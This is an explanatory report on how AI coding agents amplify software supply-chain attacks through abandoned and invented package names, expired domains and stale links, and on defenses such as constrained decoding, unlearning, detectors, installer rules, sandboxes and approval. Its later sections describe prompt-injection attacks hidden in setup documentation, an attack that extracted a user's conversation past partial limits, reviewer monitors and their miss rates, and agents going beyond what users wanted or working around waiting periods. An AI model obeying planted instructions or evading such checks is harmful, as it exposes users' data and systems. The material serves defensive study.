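In the cases above, a stranger takes over the address that users request. A stranger can also use an abandoned account name to get permission to publish under a package name that still belongs to its rightful owner. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes such a flaw in npm, which GitHub owns.

The flaw was in npm's Trusted Publishing feature. A developer can set npm to accept new versions of a package from a particular GitHub repository, which avoids storing a password that someone might steal. But npm identified the repository by its name rather than its permanent number. If the repository's old address became available, npm could treat a stranger who claimed it as the trusted publisher.

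The company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with more than 10 million downloads in total. They averaged about 6,700 downloads each, so most were probably not widely used, though a few may have been popular. These figures count exposed packages and don't show how many were attacked.

This kind of takeover is especially hard for users to notice. The package exists, its name is correct, and the new version comes through the official publishing system. A company that checked its documentation for unregistered packages would find nothing wrong.

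Bloom also estimated that, across dozens of organizations, agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines, not counting the dependencies those packages bring in. Bloom sells protection against such risks, and its customers may not be typical, but even a much lower rate would be more than most people could review by hand.

Bloom says it stopped one customer's agent from installing an affected package. This shows that agents use some of these packages, but not that the package contained malicious code at the time.

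GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw. Checking a repository's permanent number closes the gap because a new repository gets a different number even if it reuses the name. PyPI's version of Trusted Publishing already recorded the number of the GitHub account that owned the repository. Correcting publishing rights does not protect users who download code directly from an old GitHub address, and it does not remove bad versions that users have already installed.

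### Maintainers with expired email domains

A stranger can also gain publishing rights by registering the expired domain of a developer's email address and resetting the account's password. In May 2022, someone took over the Python package ctx this way and published versions that copied settings from users' computers, which can include passwords and access keys.

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, a 2022 study by Nusrat Zahan and colleagues, found 2,818 email addresses on expired domains among the maintainers of 1.63 million npm packages. Attackers could have used these addresses to take over 8,494 packages, about 0.5% of the total. The researchers did not try to take over the accounts, so it is unknown how many takeovers other protections would have blocked.

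The daily email domain checks that PyPI introduced in 2025 work because an expired domain usually spends weeks in a redemption period, which gives PyPI time to stop trusting an address before a new holder can receive its mail. Other services may give no such warning before someone else can claim a deleted account's name.

PyPI's checks do not detect a domain that changes owners without expiring. For example, an owner might sell a domain and forget that an old PyPI account still uses an email address at that domain. Country-code domains can also follow different expiry rules, which may give PyPI less warning.

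PyPI advises users whose only verified email address is on their own domain to add another from a major email provider, which gives them a way to recover the account if the domain expires. But people who no longer maintain their packages are unlikely to read this advice, and their accounts are the most likely to have an outdated address.

### Requests to abandoned cloud storage

Software often downloads files from cloud storage containers, whose names can also become available again. Amazon calls its containers buckets. Traditionally, two customers couldn't use the same bucket name at once, but after the owner deleted a bucket, another customer could create one with the same name.

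In February 2025 the security company watchTowr reported that it had registered the names of about 150 abandoned cloud storage buckets, which it had found referenced in software, documentation and update systems. Over two months, the buckets received more than 8 million requests, including some from government and military networks and large companies. Registering and running them cost a little over $400.

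Some of the requests were for software updates, programs and virtual machine images. A stranger could have answered them with altered files, though watchTowr did not. The number of requests does not show how many users would have run such files, because one program that checks for an update every minute would send more than 80,000 requests in two months, and some software verifies a file's signature before using it.

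The traffic nevertheless shows how long programs can keep using a name after its owner has abandoned it. Each bucket received about 27,000 requests a month on average. The expired domains studied by So and colleagues received far more, but much of that was noise from scanners. A request to a bucket has to include the bucket's name, so it is more likely to come from something that already had the reference, although some scanners guess names.

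Amazon blocked anyone from recreating the buckets that watchTowr had identified, but other abandoned names remained available. Amazon also lets a program specify which account should own a bucket, so that the request fails if the owner has changed. A developer has to add this check before the owner changes, and a plain download link in an old manual does not include it.

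## Checking package names before installation

An invented package name never had a rightful owner to record, so a defense can't use an equivalent of Amazon's ownership check and has to check the name itself. This check can run while the model is writing the name, after the answer is finished, when somebody tries to register the name, or just before an installer fetches the package.

### Letting a model write only registered names

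A registry can supply a complete list of its package names, so software can compare a name with the list while the model is still writing it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, built a system that does this for Python. PackMonitor changes the probabilities from which the model picks each token:

1. It follows the model's output without interfering until a code block contains the command "pip install".
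2. It then tests each possible next token against a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. If no listed name begins with the text so far plus that token, the token's probability becomes zero.
3. The model picks from the remaining tokens. It can end the name only where the text forms a complete name on the list.

Searching 700,000 names at every step would be slow, so the system converts the list into a form it can search quickly. The conversion takes about four seconds, but loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second.

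Liu and colleagues tested five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. The system reduced the share of recommended packages that were invented from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. The models' scores on a standard programming test stayed the same, as expected, because the system restricts only install commands. Retraining one model on correct examples lowered its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but also reduced the share of programming problems it solved from 72.6% to 45.7%.

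PackMonitor produces no invented names in the test because it permits only names on the list, and the test counts a name as invented only if it is missing from that list. The model may still recommend the wrong package. When PackMonitor blocks an invented name, the model may instead write the name of an unrelated package that starts with the same letters. The user then installs the wrong software instead of getting an error message. Liu and colleagues do not report testing whether the substitute packages suited the task.

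The guarantee also depends on the package list. Each update adds new packages, including hostile ones, and the model can't suggest a new legitimate package until the list is updated. The tests covered install commands in chat answers, but not requirements files, build settings or agents carrying out tasks. The method requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

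A company that runs its own model could replace the full PyPI list with a list of packages it has approved. The model could still choose an unsuitable package, but not one that an attacker had registered under an invented name.

### Other ways to guide the model

In August 2026, Djire and colleagues compared seven defenses that work while a model is answering and need no retraining. They tested eight open models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in each of four languages: Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. The table shows the average share of invented package names across the 32 combinations of model and language.

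| Defense | How it works | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model picks at random among likely tokens | 29.7% |
| Retrieval | A search adds matching registry entries to the prompt | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding | The model always picks the likeliest token | 25.6% |
| Self-Refine | The model reviews and revises its own answer | 25.6% |
| Nudging | A second model supplies tokens when the first is unsure | 26.5% |
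| Contrastive decoding | Favors tokens that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one | 29.8% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Uses the next method, but only at selected tokens | 33.8% |
| DoLa | Favors tokens that gain probability in the model's later layers | 38.0% |

Retrieval had the best average, but its effect depended on the language. It cut the rate from 22% to 11% in Python, from 35% to 12% in Ruby and from 38% to 13% in Rust. In JavaScript it raised the rate from 23% to 36%, and seven of the eight models did worse. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the search index or its settings. Unlike PackMonitor, retrieval only makes suggestions, and the model can ignore them or build new false names from them.

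Greedy decoding adds no overhead and gave the best balance between avoiding invented names and recommending useful packages. Some of its advantage arises because the undefended models it was compared with ran at a temperature of 1.0, a fairly random setting.

Several defenses made the generated code worse. When the researchers asked for complete programs, 29% of one model's Rust programs had syntax errors with nudging. Six of the eight models produced almost no syntax errors when undefended or when using greedy decoding. The researchers left retrieval out of this test because their version affected only the list of recommended packages, so its effect on code quality is unknown.

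Retrieval and Self-Refine were also the two best defenses when the prompt itself contained an invented name. Across the eight models, retrieval lowered the average rate for Python from 73% to 38%, and Self-Refine lowered it to 53%. Methods that only change how the model picks tokens gave no reliable protection. A false name in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce that name, and these methods add no outside information to correct it.

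All eight models are small, and their average rate without a defense was at least six times that of the larger models in Churilov's study. The defenses might remove a larger or smaller share of the errors that better models still make.

### Training a model to stop inventing names

Retraining can lower the rate without adding a check to every answer. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, developed a method called adaptive unlearning, which repeats a cycle:

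1. The model answers prompts that tend to produce invented package names.
2. A program looks up each name in a copy of PyPI's list and labels it real or invented.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely.
4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the cycle continues.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a total penalty, or loss, with three parts:

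Total loss = 1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on all other text

The first and third parts shrink when the model gives the text a higher probability. The second shrinks when the model gives invented names a lower probability than it did before training. The third part keeps the rest of the model's writing stable. Without it, an early version lost much of its coding ability and sometimes wrote without stopping.

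The method lowered the share of invented package names from 21.2% to 2.6% in a model with 7 billion parameters and from 27.8% to 6.1% in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, but the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. A simpler method that only trains the model away from invented names lowered the shares to 7.2% and 13.8% and barely changed either model's coding score. With the simpler method, the larger model therefore invents more names but scores higher on the coding tests.

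The test was also fairly easy. The researchers trained the model on 20 prompts and tested it on 40 reworded versions of the same tasks. The results show that the model learned more than the exact wording of its training prompts, but not how it would handle new tasks.

The main security weakness is the lookup in the second step. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the program labels it real and training makes the model recommend it more often, with nothing in the process to reveal the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and advise developers to use a package list that has been checked for such registrations.

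Churilov points out that strangers rarely register invented package names, but it does happen. They had registered about 1% of the invented names in his study within six months. Retrieval and PackMonitor are also vulnerable to this because they treat registered names as valid. An older copy of the registry would leave out recent hostile packages, but a model trained on it would also learn to avoid new legitimate ones.

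### Checking the finished answer

Users who cannot change the model can still check the package names in its answer. The simplest method is an existence check, which means looking up each name in the package registry.

Checking that a package name exists stops only names that would have failed to install anyway. The check is still worth doing because it keeps invented names out of requirements files and installation guides, where they could remain until somebody registers them.

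Checking that a package name exists in a registry does not catch malicious packages that attackers have already registered. It also lets through real packages that don't suit the task, such as tabula when someone needs tabula-py. The check can also reject correct code if it treats an import name as a package name or searches a public registry for a company's private package.

Two detectors from 2026 try to catch hostile packages by also examining their registry records. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, from June, describes one that attaches a probability to each warning. The starting values are:

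- 98% if the name is missing from PyPI
- 40% if the package is recent and has had a single release
- 30% if it is recent and names no author
- 25% if it is recent and has a one-word description or none

"Recent" means registered within about 180 days of the test. If several rules apply, the detector uses the highest value.

These values change as people review the warnings. The 30% is treated as three bad cases out of ten, so one false alarm lowers it to 3 in 11, or 27%, and 20 false alarms lower it to 3 in 30, or 10%. The 98% is treated as coming from 100 cases, so it changes more slowly. A company could automatically block anything above 90% and ask a person to review anything between 20% and 90%.

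The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 Python programs from six models. A PyPI lookup had labeled 244 of them as containing an invented package name. All 244 were responses to prompts that asked for obscure or nonexistent libraries.

| Version of the detector | Warnings that were correct | Programs with invented names it found |
|---|---|---|
| Missing names only | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| Missing names and registry records | 91.5% | 88.1% |

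The test cannot show whether checking registry records helps, because it treated every registered package as safe. Even a correct warning about a malicious registered package would have counted as an error. The second version seems worse because it gave ten more warnings, all counted as errors, about two registered packages that nobody has shown to be malicious. The 25%, 30% and 40% are the researchers' own estimates, not measured rates.

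Raj and Sahu's detector, from August, looks up each name, then passes registered packages to a classifier. The classifier uses ten features, but two of them, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, provide 82% of its signal. A simple rule based on those two features did as well, averaging 0.99 to the classifier's 0.98 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Both scores are uncertain because the test for each model contained only 2 to 12 invented names.

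An attacker could probably get past either version by adding a GitHub link and making the package look well maintained, though Raj and Sahu did not test this. PyPI's public data lists no maintainers for most projects, so small legitimate packages can look suspicious, and new ones may look that way for months.

If the model's second attempt also triggered a warning, Raj and Sahu's system passed the task to a larger model. The system finished without a warning on 76% of 300 prompts, many designed to cause errors. The larger model resolved only 14 of the 85 tasks it attempted, probably because both models came from the Llama family and invented many of the same names. A model from another family might do better.

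Much of the improvement during development came from parsing the answers correctly. The first version failed on 79% of a smaller set of prompts, partly because it mistook ordinary English words for package names. Better name extraction and a table of import names reduced the failure rate to about 29%, although the sets of prompts were not identical.

Neither study measures false alarms in ordinary use, which could affect whether people keep such a detector on. In the earlier example of a company whose tools mention 10,000 packages, about 9,600 of the mentions refer to real packages, and about four lead to a stranger's package under an invented name. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the real packages would raise about 96 false alarms for those four mentions, and the four packages might be harmless.

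### What registries can block

A registry can protect all of its users at once by refusing to let strangers register risky names. PyPI and npm already have such rules, though they wrote most of them without language models in mind.

PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm reserves each scope for its owner. PyPI also normalizes names, so if a model gets only the punctuation or capitalization of a name wrong, the user still gets the right package. For example, a request for scikit_learn leads to scikit-learn.

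The reviews by PyPI Security and Socket for Churilov give some idea of how much these rules block. The reviewers found that outsiders could still register 41 of the shared Python names and 12 of the 18 JavaScript names. Of the other six JavaScript names, four were in Ember's scope, one was already a published package, and one was an npm security placeholder.

Both reviews covered the list before Churilov corrected it. He first reported 109 Python names on that list but later counted 121 in the stored data, so the 41 names open to registration were either 38% or 34% of the Python total. PyPI Security did not say which 41 names these were, so it is unclear how many are among the 88 Python names on the corrected list. All 12 of the JavaScript names are still on the corrected list.

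PyPI could reserve the 41 names and npm the 12. The registries could afford to repeat the search for each generation of models, since Churilov's tests cost about $1,160 in model fees. The larger drawback is that developers could find a sensible name for a real project already reserved, so it makes most sense to reserve names that several models invent. Users would still need other protection, because more than half of the mentions of invented names in Churilov's study were of names outside the shared list.

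Registries also remove malicious packages, but usually after some people have installed them. Removing a package gives lasting protection only if the registry keeps its name blocked, because models may keep suggesting it. Besides the 23 names with a history of malware, the models in Churilov's study suggested 15 JavaScript names whose packages were no longer published on npm. Two of those also had malware records.

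A registry could use its own logs to decide which names to protect first. When someone tries to install a package that does not exist, the registry returns an error. Counting these errors would show which missing names people and agents request, whereas tests like Churilov's show only which names models produce. The counts would also include names from typing errors and outdated instructions, which are dangerous too because an attacker could register them.

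An attacker could use the same records to find the missing names that are requested most often. A registry would therefore have to keep the detailed counts private, and a company whose internal package server logs its employees' failed requests would have to do the same. Attackers could also send false requests to make a registry reserve useless names. No published study of invented names seems to have used these records. Outsiders can measure demand for a name only by registering it themselves, as Eriksen did with 128 npm names.

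### Rules for the installer

Installing a package can run its code immediately, so the last chance to prevent harm completely is a check before installation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) recommends a fixed check before every installation, whichever model an agent uses. Such a check runs outside the model and applies the same rule every time, whereas in the paper's tests the same model recognized an attack when run in one agent program but missed it in another.

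The paper proposes ranking package sources. The installer would accept packages from PyPI and warn about known vulnerabilities. It would ask for confirmation before using an unfamiliar registry and would refuse unencrypted connections. As of July 2026, no agent or package manager had such a ranking built in. The ranking would help against instructions that send an agent to an attacker's registry, but it would not stop slopsquatting on PyPI, because those packages come from a trusted source.

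Other rules apply to the package itself:

| Rule | Stranger's package under an invented name | Real but wrong package | Harmful update to a trusted package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Approved-package list | Blocks it unless a reviewer approved it | Blocks it unless a reviewer approved it | Allows it unless the list fixes the version |
| Lockfile with hashes | Keeps it if it was the first choice | Keeps it if it was the first choice | Blocks it until someone updates the lockfile |
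| Waiting period | Blocks it while it is new | Allows it if it is old enough | Delays it if the rule covers each version |

An approved-package list stops the most bad packages because it blocks everything that nobody has approved, including packages not known to be bad. A company can enforce the list by making its computers install only from an internal server that holds the approved packages. This also covers each package's dependencies, which a check of the model's answer would miss.

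Someone has to review the requests. Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer, but many of those are presumably the same popular packages on every machine, so a company would have fewer than 70 per computer to review. The review also has to be careful, because a reviewer who only confirms that a package exists and has a plausible description could approve an attacker's package for the whole company.

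A lockfile with hashes protects users if a stranger later takes over a package, as with umap, but it doesn't check whether the right package was chosen in the first place. If an agent chose a hostile package, the lockfile records that package's hash, and every colleague and build server that uses the lockfile installs the same hostile file.

Some installers can refuse any package that is missing from the lockfile, which prevents an agent from adding a new package just by naming it in a program. This protection disappears if the agent can also update the lockfile, so a person should review changes that add packages.

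A waiting period makes the installer refuse anything published recently, for example in the past week. This gives security companies and the registry time to find malware before most users install it. It works best when attackers publish many obviously malicious packages at once and the registry removes them within days.

An attacker can register an invented name, publish something harmless and outlast a waiting period that starts at registration. In the case JFrog reconstructed, a stranger took over a deleted Python package and added malicious code about two weeks later. A one-week wait counted from the takeover would have ended by then, but one that restarted with each new version would have delayed the malicious version by a week.

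Neither kind of wait would have reliably stopped PhantomRaven, because its data-collecting code was hosted outside the registry and could change without a new package version. The campaign had also run for about two months before Koi Security described it. An installer that refused to fetch required code from outside the registry would have blocked it on the first day.

Waiting periods also delay urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions. An agent should not be able to grant its own exceptions, since it could treat the waiting period as an error to work around.

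A package's age can be more informative when compared with the model's training cutoff. The model cannot have learned in training about a package first published after that date. Unless the name came from the user or a search, the model probably invented it and somebody registered it later. Flagging such packages would catch an attacker who registered the name after the cutoff, even if they then waited a long time before using it. Djire and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to check packages against dated copies of the registry, which could support this check.

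The rule would miss names that attackers registered before the training data ended. It would also be hard to apply to agents that search the web, because they have good reasons to use new packages and can find an attacker's package in the results. For these agents, it is safest to install approved packages automatically and have a person decide on the rest, with installation isolated from passwords and company data in case that person makes a mistake.

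## Limiting what agents fetch and run

A list of registered names helps only with packages. Agents also open web pages, copy repositories and install skills, and nobody keeps a complete list of the trustworthy ones. Some defenses work for every kind of name. An agent can look up a name and check who controls the target before using it. Its user can limit the damage if both checks fail, and the companies that publish names for agents can keep them up to date.

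### Searching before fetching

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* provides the best evidence that looking up a name helps. The researchers asked the coding agent Cursor CLI 1,500 times for one of five recent GitHub repositories, using three models and up to nine wordings of the request. The agent, which could choose to search the web first, gave a usable address in 1,381 runs.

| | Right repository | Wrong or invented address | Total |
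|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) | 939 |
| Agent did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) | 442 |

Overall, 500 of the 1,381 addresses (36%) were wrong. If every run had gone as well as those with a search, under 7% would have been wrong.

The agent decided for itself whether to search, so this was not a controlled experiment. The runs with a search also differed from the others in model, request wording and repository. When asked to clone one of the repositories, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 searched in at least 94% of runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When asked to print the command for cloning it, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs and the other two in 10% or fewer.

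Searching probably explains most of the difference, since a model can rarely know who owns a repository newer than its training data. In a separate test of Google's Gemini CLI, the agent searched in only about 15% of 500 runs, and all the correct addresses came from those runs.

However, the estimate of under 7% is probably too low. One of the five repositories shares its name with another project. With two of the wordings, Gemini searched for it every time and still gave a wrong address in 39% and 55% of runs. This repository accounted for 16% of all runs, and the agent did not search in many of them. If the agent always searched and was wrong 39% to 55% of the time, this repository alone would add 6 to 9 percentage points to the overall error rate.

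Search results can also be wrong or manipulated, and the assistants in Netcraft's test sometimes gave malicious links despite searching the web. Marketplaces can also rank the right skill too low. Three ClawHub skills with Chinese documentation did not appear in the top ten results when the request was in English.

The researchers propose making the search compulsory, for example by blocking the tool that fetches repositories until the agent has searched. When the search finds the right name, the agent no longer uses the wrong one, which removes the first condition for harm. There seem to be no published tests of a compulsory search, and none of the companies that replied to the researchers committed to one. ClawHub came closest, as it is considering changes that would make assistants search for a skill and verify its details before installing it.

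ChatGPT has a related check for web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes safeguards against attacks that hide private data in an address, so that opening the link sends the data to the site's owner. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT freely opens addresses that OpenAI's own crawler has already seen, but treats an address it has composed itself as unsafe. As a side effect, this should stop many invented addresses, but it would probably not stop an agent from visiting an expired domain that the crawler had seen under the previous owner.

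### Checking who is behind the target

A search can find the name that other people use, but it does not show that the same owner still holds it. An agent, or a tool it calls, could check three things:

- **The age of the domain's registration.** As with links in datasets, a registration newer than the documentation suggests that the domain may have a new owner.
- **The identity of the repository.** A tool that had recorded a GitHub repository's permanent number could detect a different repository at the same address.
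- **Confirmation from the publisher.** The organization's official website might link to its GitHub account, or the package might belong to a scope that only the organization controls.

All three prevent the fourth condition, which is that users accept content without checking its origin. Only the third can confirm a name that has no earlier record.

No published study seems to have tested agents that make these checks. A domain-age check that treated every new owner as an attacker would raise many false alarms. In the EchoLoc study, only about 14% of the re-registered domains that customers still requested were malicious. But an agent that is about to install software has good reason to stop even if the new owner is harmless, because the domain no longer leads to what the documentation's author intended.

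### Good with names, bad with sources

Without such tools, agents have to judge sources themselves, and they often do it badly. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested nine combinations of agent program and model, using Claude Code, Codex CLI, Copilot CLI and Cursor. Each agent received a software project with a problem planted in its files and a request to install everything the project needed, with no mention of security. The researchers counted the problem as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything.

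The table adds up the results for all nine combinations.

| Planted problem | Caught before installation |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 (99%) |
| Swapped letters in the project's list of packages | 270 of 270 (100%) |
| Plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) |
| Unfamiliar package server on the internet | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Package server at a local address | 17 of 90 (19%) |
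| Package version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 (0%) |
| Error message that suggests installing a package | 90 of 90 (100%) |

The agents corrected almost every obvious misspelling, but most of them installed packages from an untrusted server when the project's files specified one. Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code caught both internet and local servers every time. Copilot CLI caught the internet server every time with both of its models, and the other six combinations of tool and model never caught it. Installing from a local address is less worrying, because developers often have good reasons to run a package server on their own computer.

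Detection depended on the agent program as well as the model. Opus 4.8 caught the local server in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern with the internet server, catching it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. The researchers attribute the first result to a pause before Claude Code runs a command, and the second to security instructions that Copilot CLI gives its models.

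The experiment tested sources that an attacker had added to a project, not names that had lost their owner. It is still relevant because a company's old package server may be on a domain that later expires. An agent would find the server's address in genuine documentation, and these results suggest that the agent would usually trust that address.

Security instructions help only with the dangers they mention. When the researchers told three Codex models to be careful about package sources, the share of runs that caught an unfamiliar server rose from 0% to 93% with the most specific wording. The same wording had no effect on how the models handled vulnerable versions. In a separate test, an instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's result from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10.

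A warning after installation is often too late, because the package's code may already have run. In 68 of the 91 runs that installed a package under a wrong name, the agent pointed out the problem after installing it.

The researchers also built a check that runs automatically before Claude Code installs a Python package. Among other things, it looks at whether the package exists, how old it is and whether its source is trusted. It caught 10 of the 11 planted problems, missing only the suggestion in an error message, which every agent had caught without the check. They had designed it for those same problems, so the test shows that such a check is feasible but not how well it would handle new ones. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, and the rate may be higher for less popular packages, which are more likely to look suspicious.

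### Treating fetched text as data

An agent that does reach a stranger's page can still treat the text as information to read, not as instructions to follow. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, Claude Code uses two checks to support this:

1. A scanner examines pages, files and other material before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the scanner adds a warning.
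2. A separate model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the fetched text, so a hostile page can't influence it directly.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with both checks on, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automatic reviewer on. Without these protections, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of Claude's resistance came from the models themselves.

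Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Even with a perfect result on 72 scenarios, about 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed at least occasionally.

Setup instructions are a harder case because the user wants the agent to follow them. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* cites a study by Qu and colleagues in which openly malicious instructions never worked against strong defenses. When the researchers put the same attack in documentation that the agent reused, it worked 11.6% to 33.5% of the time. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, several coding tools ran a harmful test script from a repository whose instructions looked like an ordinary setup guide and never addressed an AI.

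Treating text as data therefore weakens the fourth condition without removing it.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Isolation limits what a stranger's code can reach once it runs, but it removes none of the four conditions. A sandbox restricts which files a program can use and which sites it can contact. The main coding agents have very different default settings, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Security & Network* and the documentation of GitHub and Anthropic.

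| Agent | Default internet access | Other default limits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Off for commands, with web searches using stored results | Writes only to the current workspace and asks before going further |
| Codex cloud | Available during setup, off while the agent works | Isolated container, with stored secrets removed before the agent starts |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Not restricted by a sandbox unless the user turns one on | On most paid individual and team plans, a separate model reviews risky actions |
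| Claude Code cloud | Approved sites only | Isolated virtual machine, with the user's GitHub token kept outside it |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Approved sites, including the main package registries | Warns the user when it blocks a request |
| Cursor cloud agents | Unrestricted | Isolated virtual machine, but all commands run without approval |

Turning off internet access gives the most protection, because a command then can't download a stranger's package. Codex's stored search results may also protect against a page that a new domain owner has just changed, though OpenAI advises users to treat these results as untrusted.

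A list of approved sites offers less protection if it includes public registries. Copilot's default list lets the agent install an attacker's package from PyPI or npm but can stop the package from sending data to an unlisted server. GitHub warns that its firewall covers only programs the agent starts from its command line, not configured setup steps or separately connected tools, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

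Codex cloud installs a project's packages during setup, when it has both internet access and the stored secrets. A wrong name in the package list would therefore do its damage before the stricter limits apply. Companies can reduce this risk by checking the list before setup and giving the setup stage only the secrets it needs.

Partial limits can fail. The personal assistant ZeroClaw blocks a common command for sending data, but the attack in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* still extracted the user's conversation in all ten trials. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs, so Anthropic recommends a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox around the whole program when nobody is approving the agent's actions.

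Storing fewer credentials where an agent runs limits the damage malicious code can do, even if the sandbox fails. An agent on a developer's computer typically inherits all the access keys in that developer's working environment. Replacing them with short-lived keys that grant only the access the task requires would leave much less to steal.

Another option is to stop packages from running scripts during installation. This would have blocked the test code in the JavaScript version of the experiment in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, but not in the Python version, where the code ran when the agent loaded the package to check that it worked. The malware in the August 2026 npm flood also ran when a program loaded the package. Blocking install scripts therefore helps most if someone inspects the package before using it.

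Anthropic says isolation reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate the risk. An isolated program can still alter any project it can write to and, if it has internet access, leak any data it can read. No public study seems to have measured how much these limits reduce harm from stale or invented names.

### Human approval

Many agents ask the user before they run a risky command. This can keep the fourth condition from holding, but only if the user checks what the command will fetch. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

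In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one approval request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

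Together, the humans and the automatic reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the automatic reviewer alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its reviewer works. The reviewer also did worse in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. But it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

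A wrong package name is harder to spot than an obviously dangerous command, so people and automatic reviewers may miss it more often. Anthropic's reviewer does not receive search results or fetched pages, so it can't distinguish an identifier the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect the reviewer from hostile text. By default, the reviewer also allows packages already on the project's own list, so it would allow an invented name that an agent had added earlier. Its rule against running code from outside repositories could help when an agent copies the wrong repository.

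People may pay more attention if agents ask for approval less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections are surely about the approach rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. An agent could ask only before first using a package, account or domain, and show its registration date and current owner.

Frequent requests also encourage people to turn approval off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips it. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automatic reviewer by default. Codex still sends approval requests to users unless they choose its automatic reviewer.

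### Maintaining published documentation

Publishers can prevent some of these problems before an agent arrives. Checking whether names exist would have revealed the unregistered ones in Hertz's scan, which Schneier describes.

Removing an unowned name from the documentation breaks the first condition only for new readers, while registering the name breaks the second condition for everyone. Publishers can also prevent the second condition by keeping domains and accounts they no longer use, as long as someone remembers to renew them.

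A survey on the blog rud.is found llms.txt files at about a third of 100 well-known cybersecurity companies. The security company Trustwave has changed its name to LevelBlue, but its old domain still has a file that directs agents to the new site. Another company's file sent agents to a password-protected test version of its website, at an address belonging to a hosting provider. If the company gives up that address, someone else may be able to claim it. The blog post recommends leaving test addresses out of these files.

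It also recommends putting the date of the last update in each file. A date helps readers judge whether the instructions are still current, and an agent could compare it with the registration date of any domain the file mentions.

Some long files contain about a thousand links, which makes checking them by hand impractical. According to Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, 44.9% of the files also advertise an address where agents can connect to a service. A publisher could check the documentation automatically whenever it changes and at regular intervals.

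The publisher needs to record the domain's registration date, or the repository's permanent ID number, when it first adds a link, so it can later tell whether a stranger has taken over the name.

No one has published before-and-after measurements of this kind of maintenance. Repeating Hertz's scan on the same domains would show whether publishers have fixed their files and how quickly new unowned names appear.
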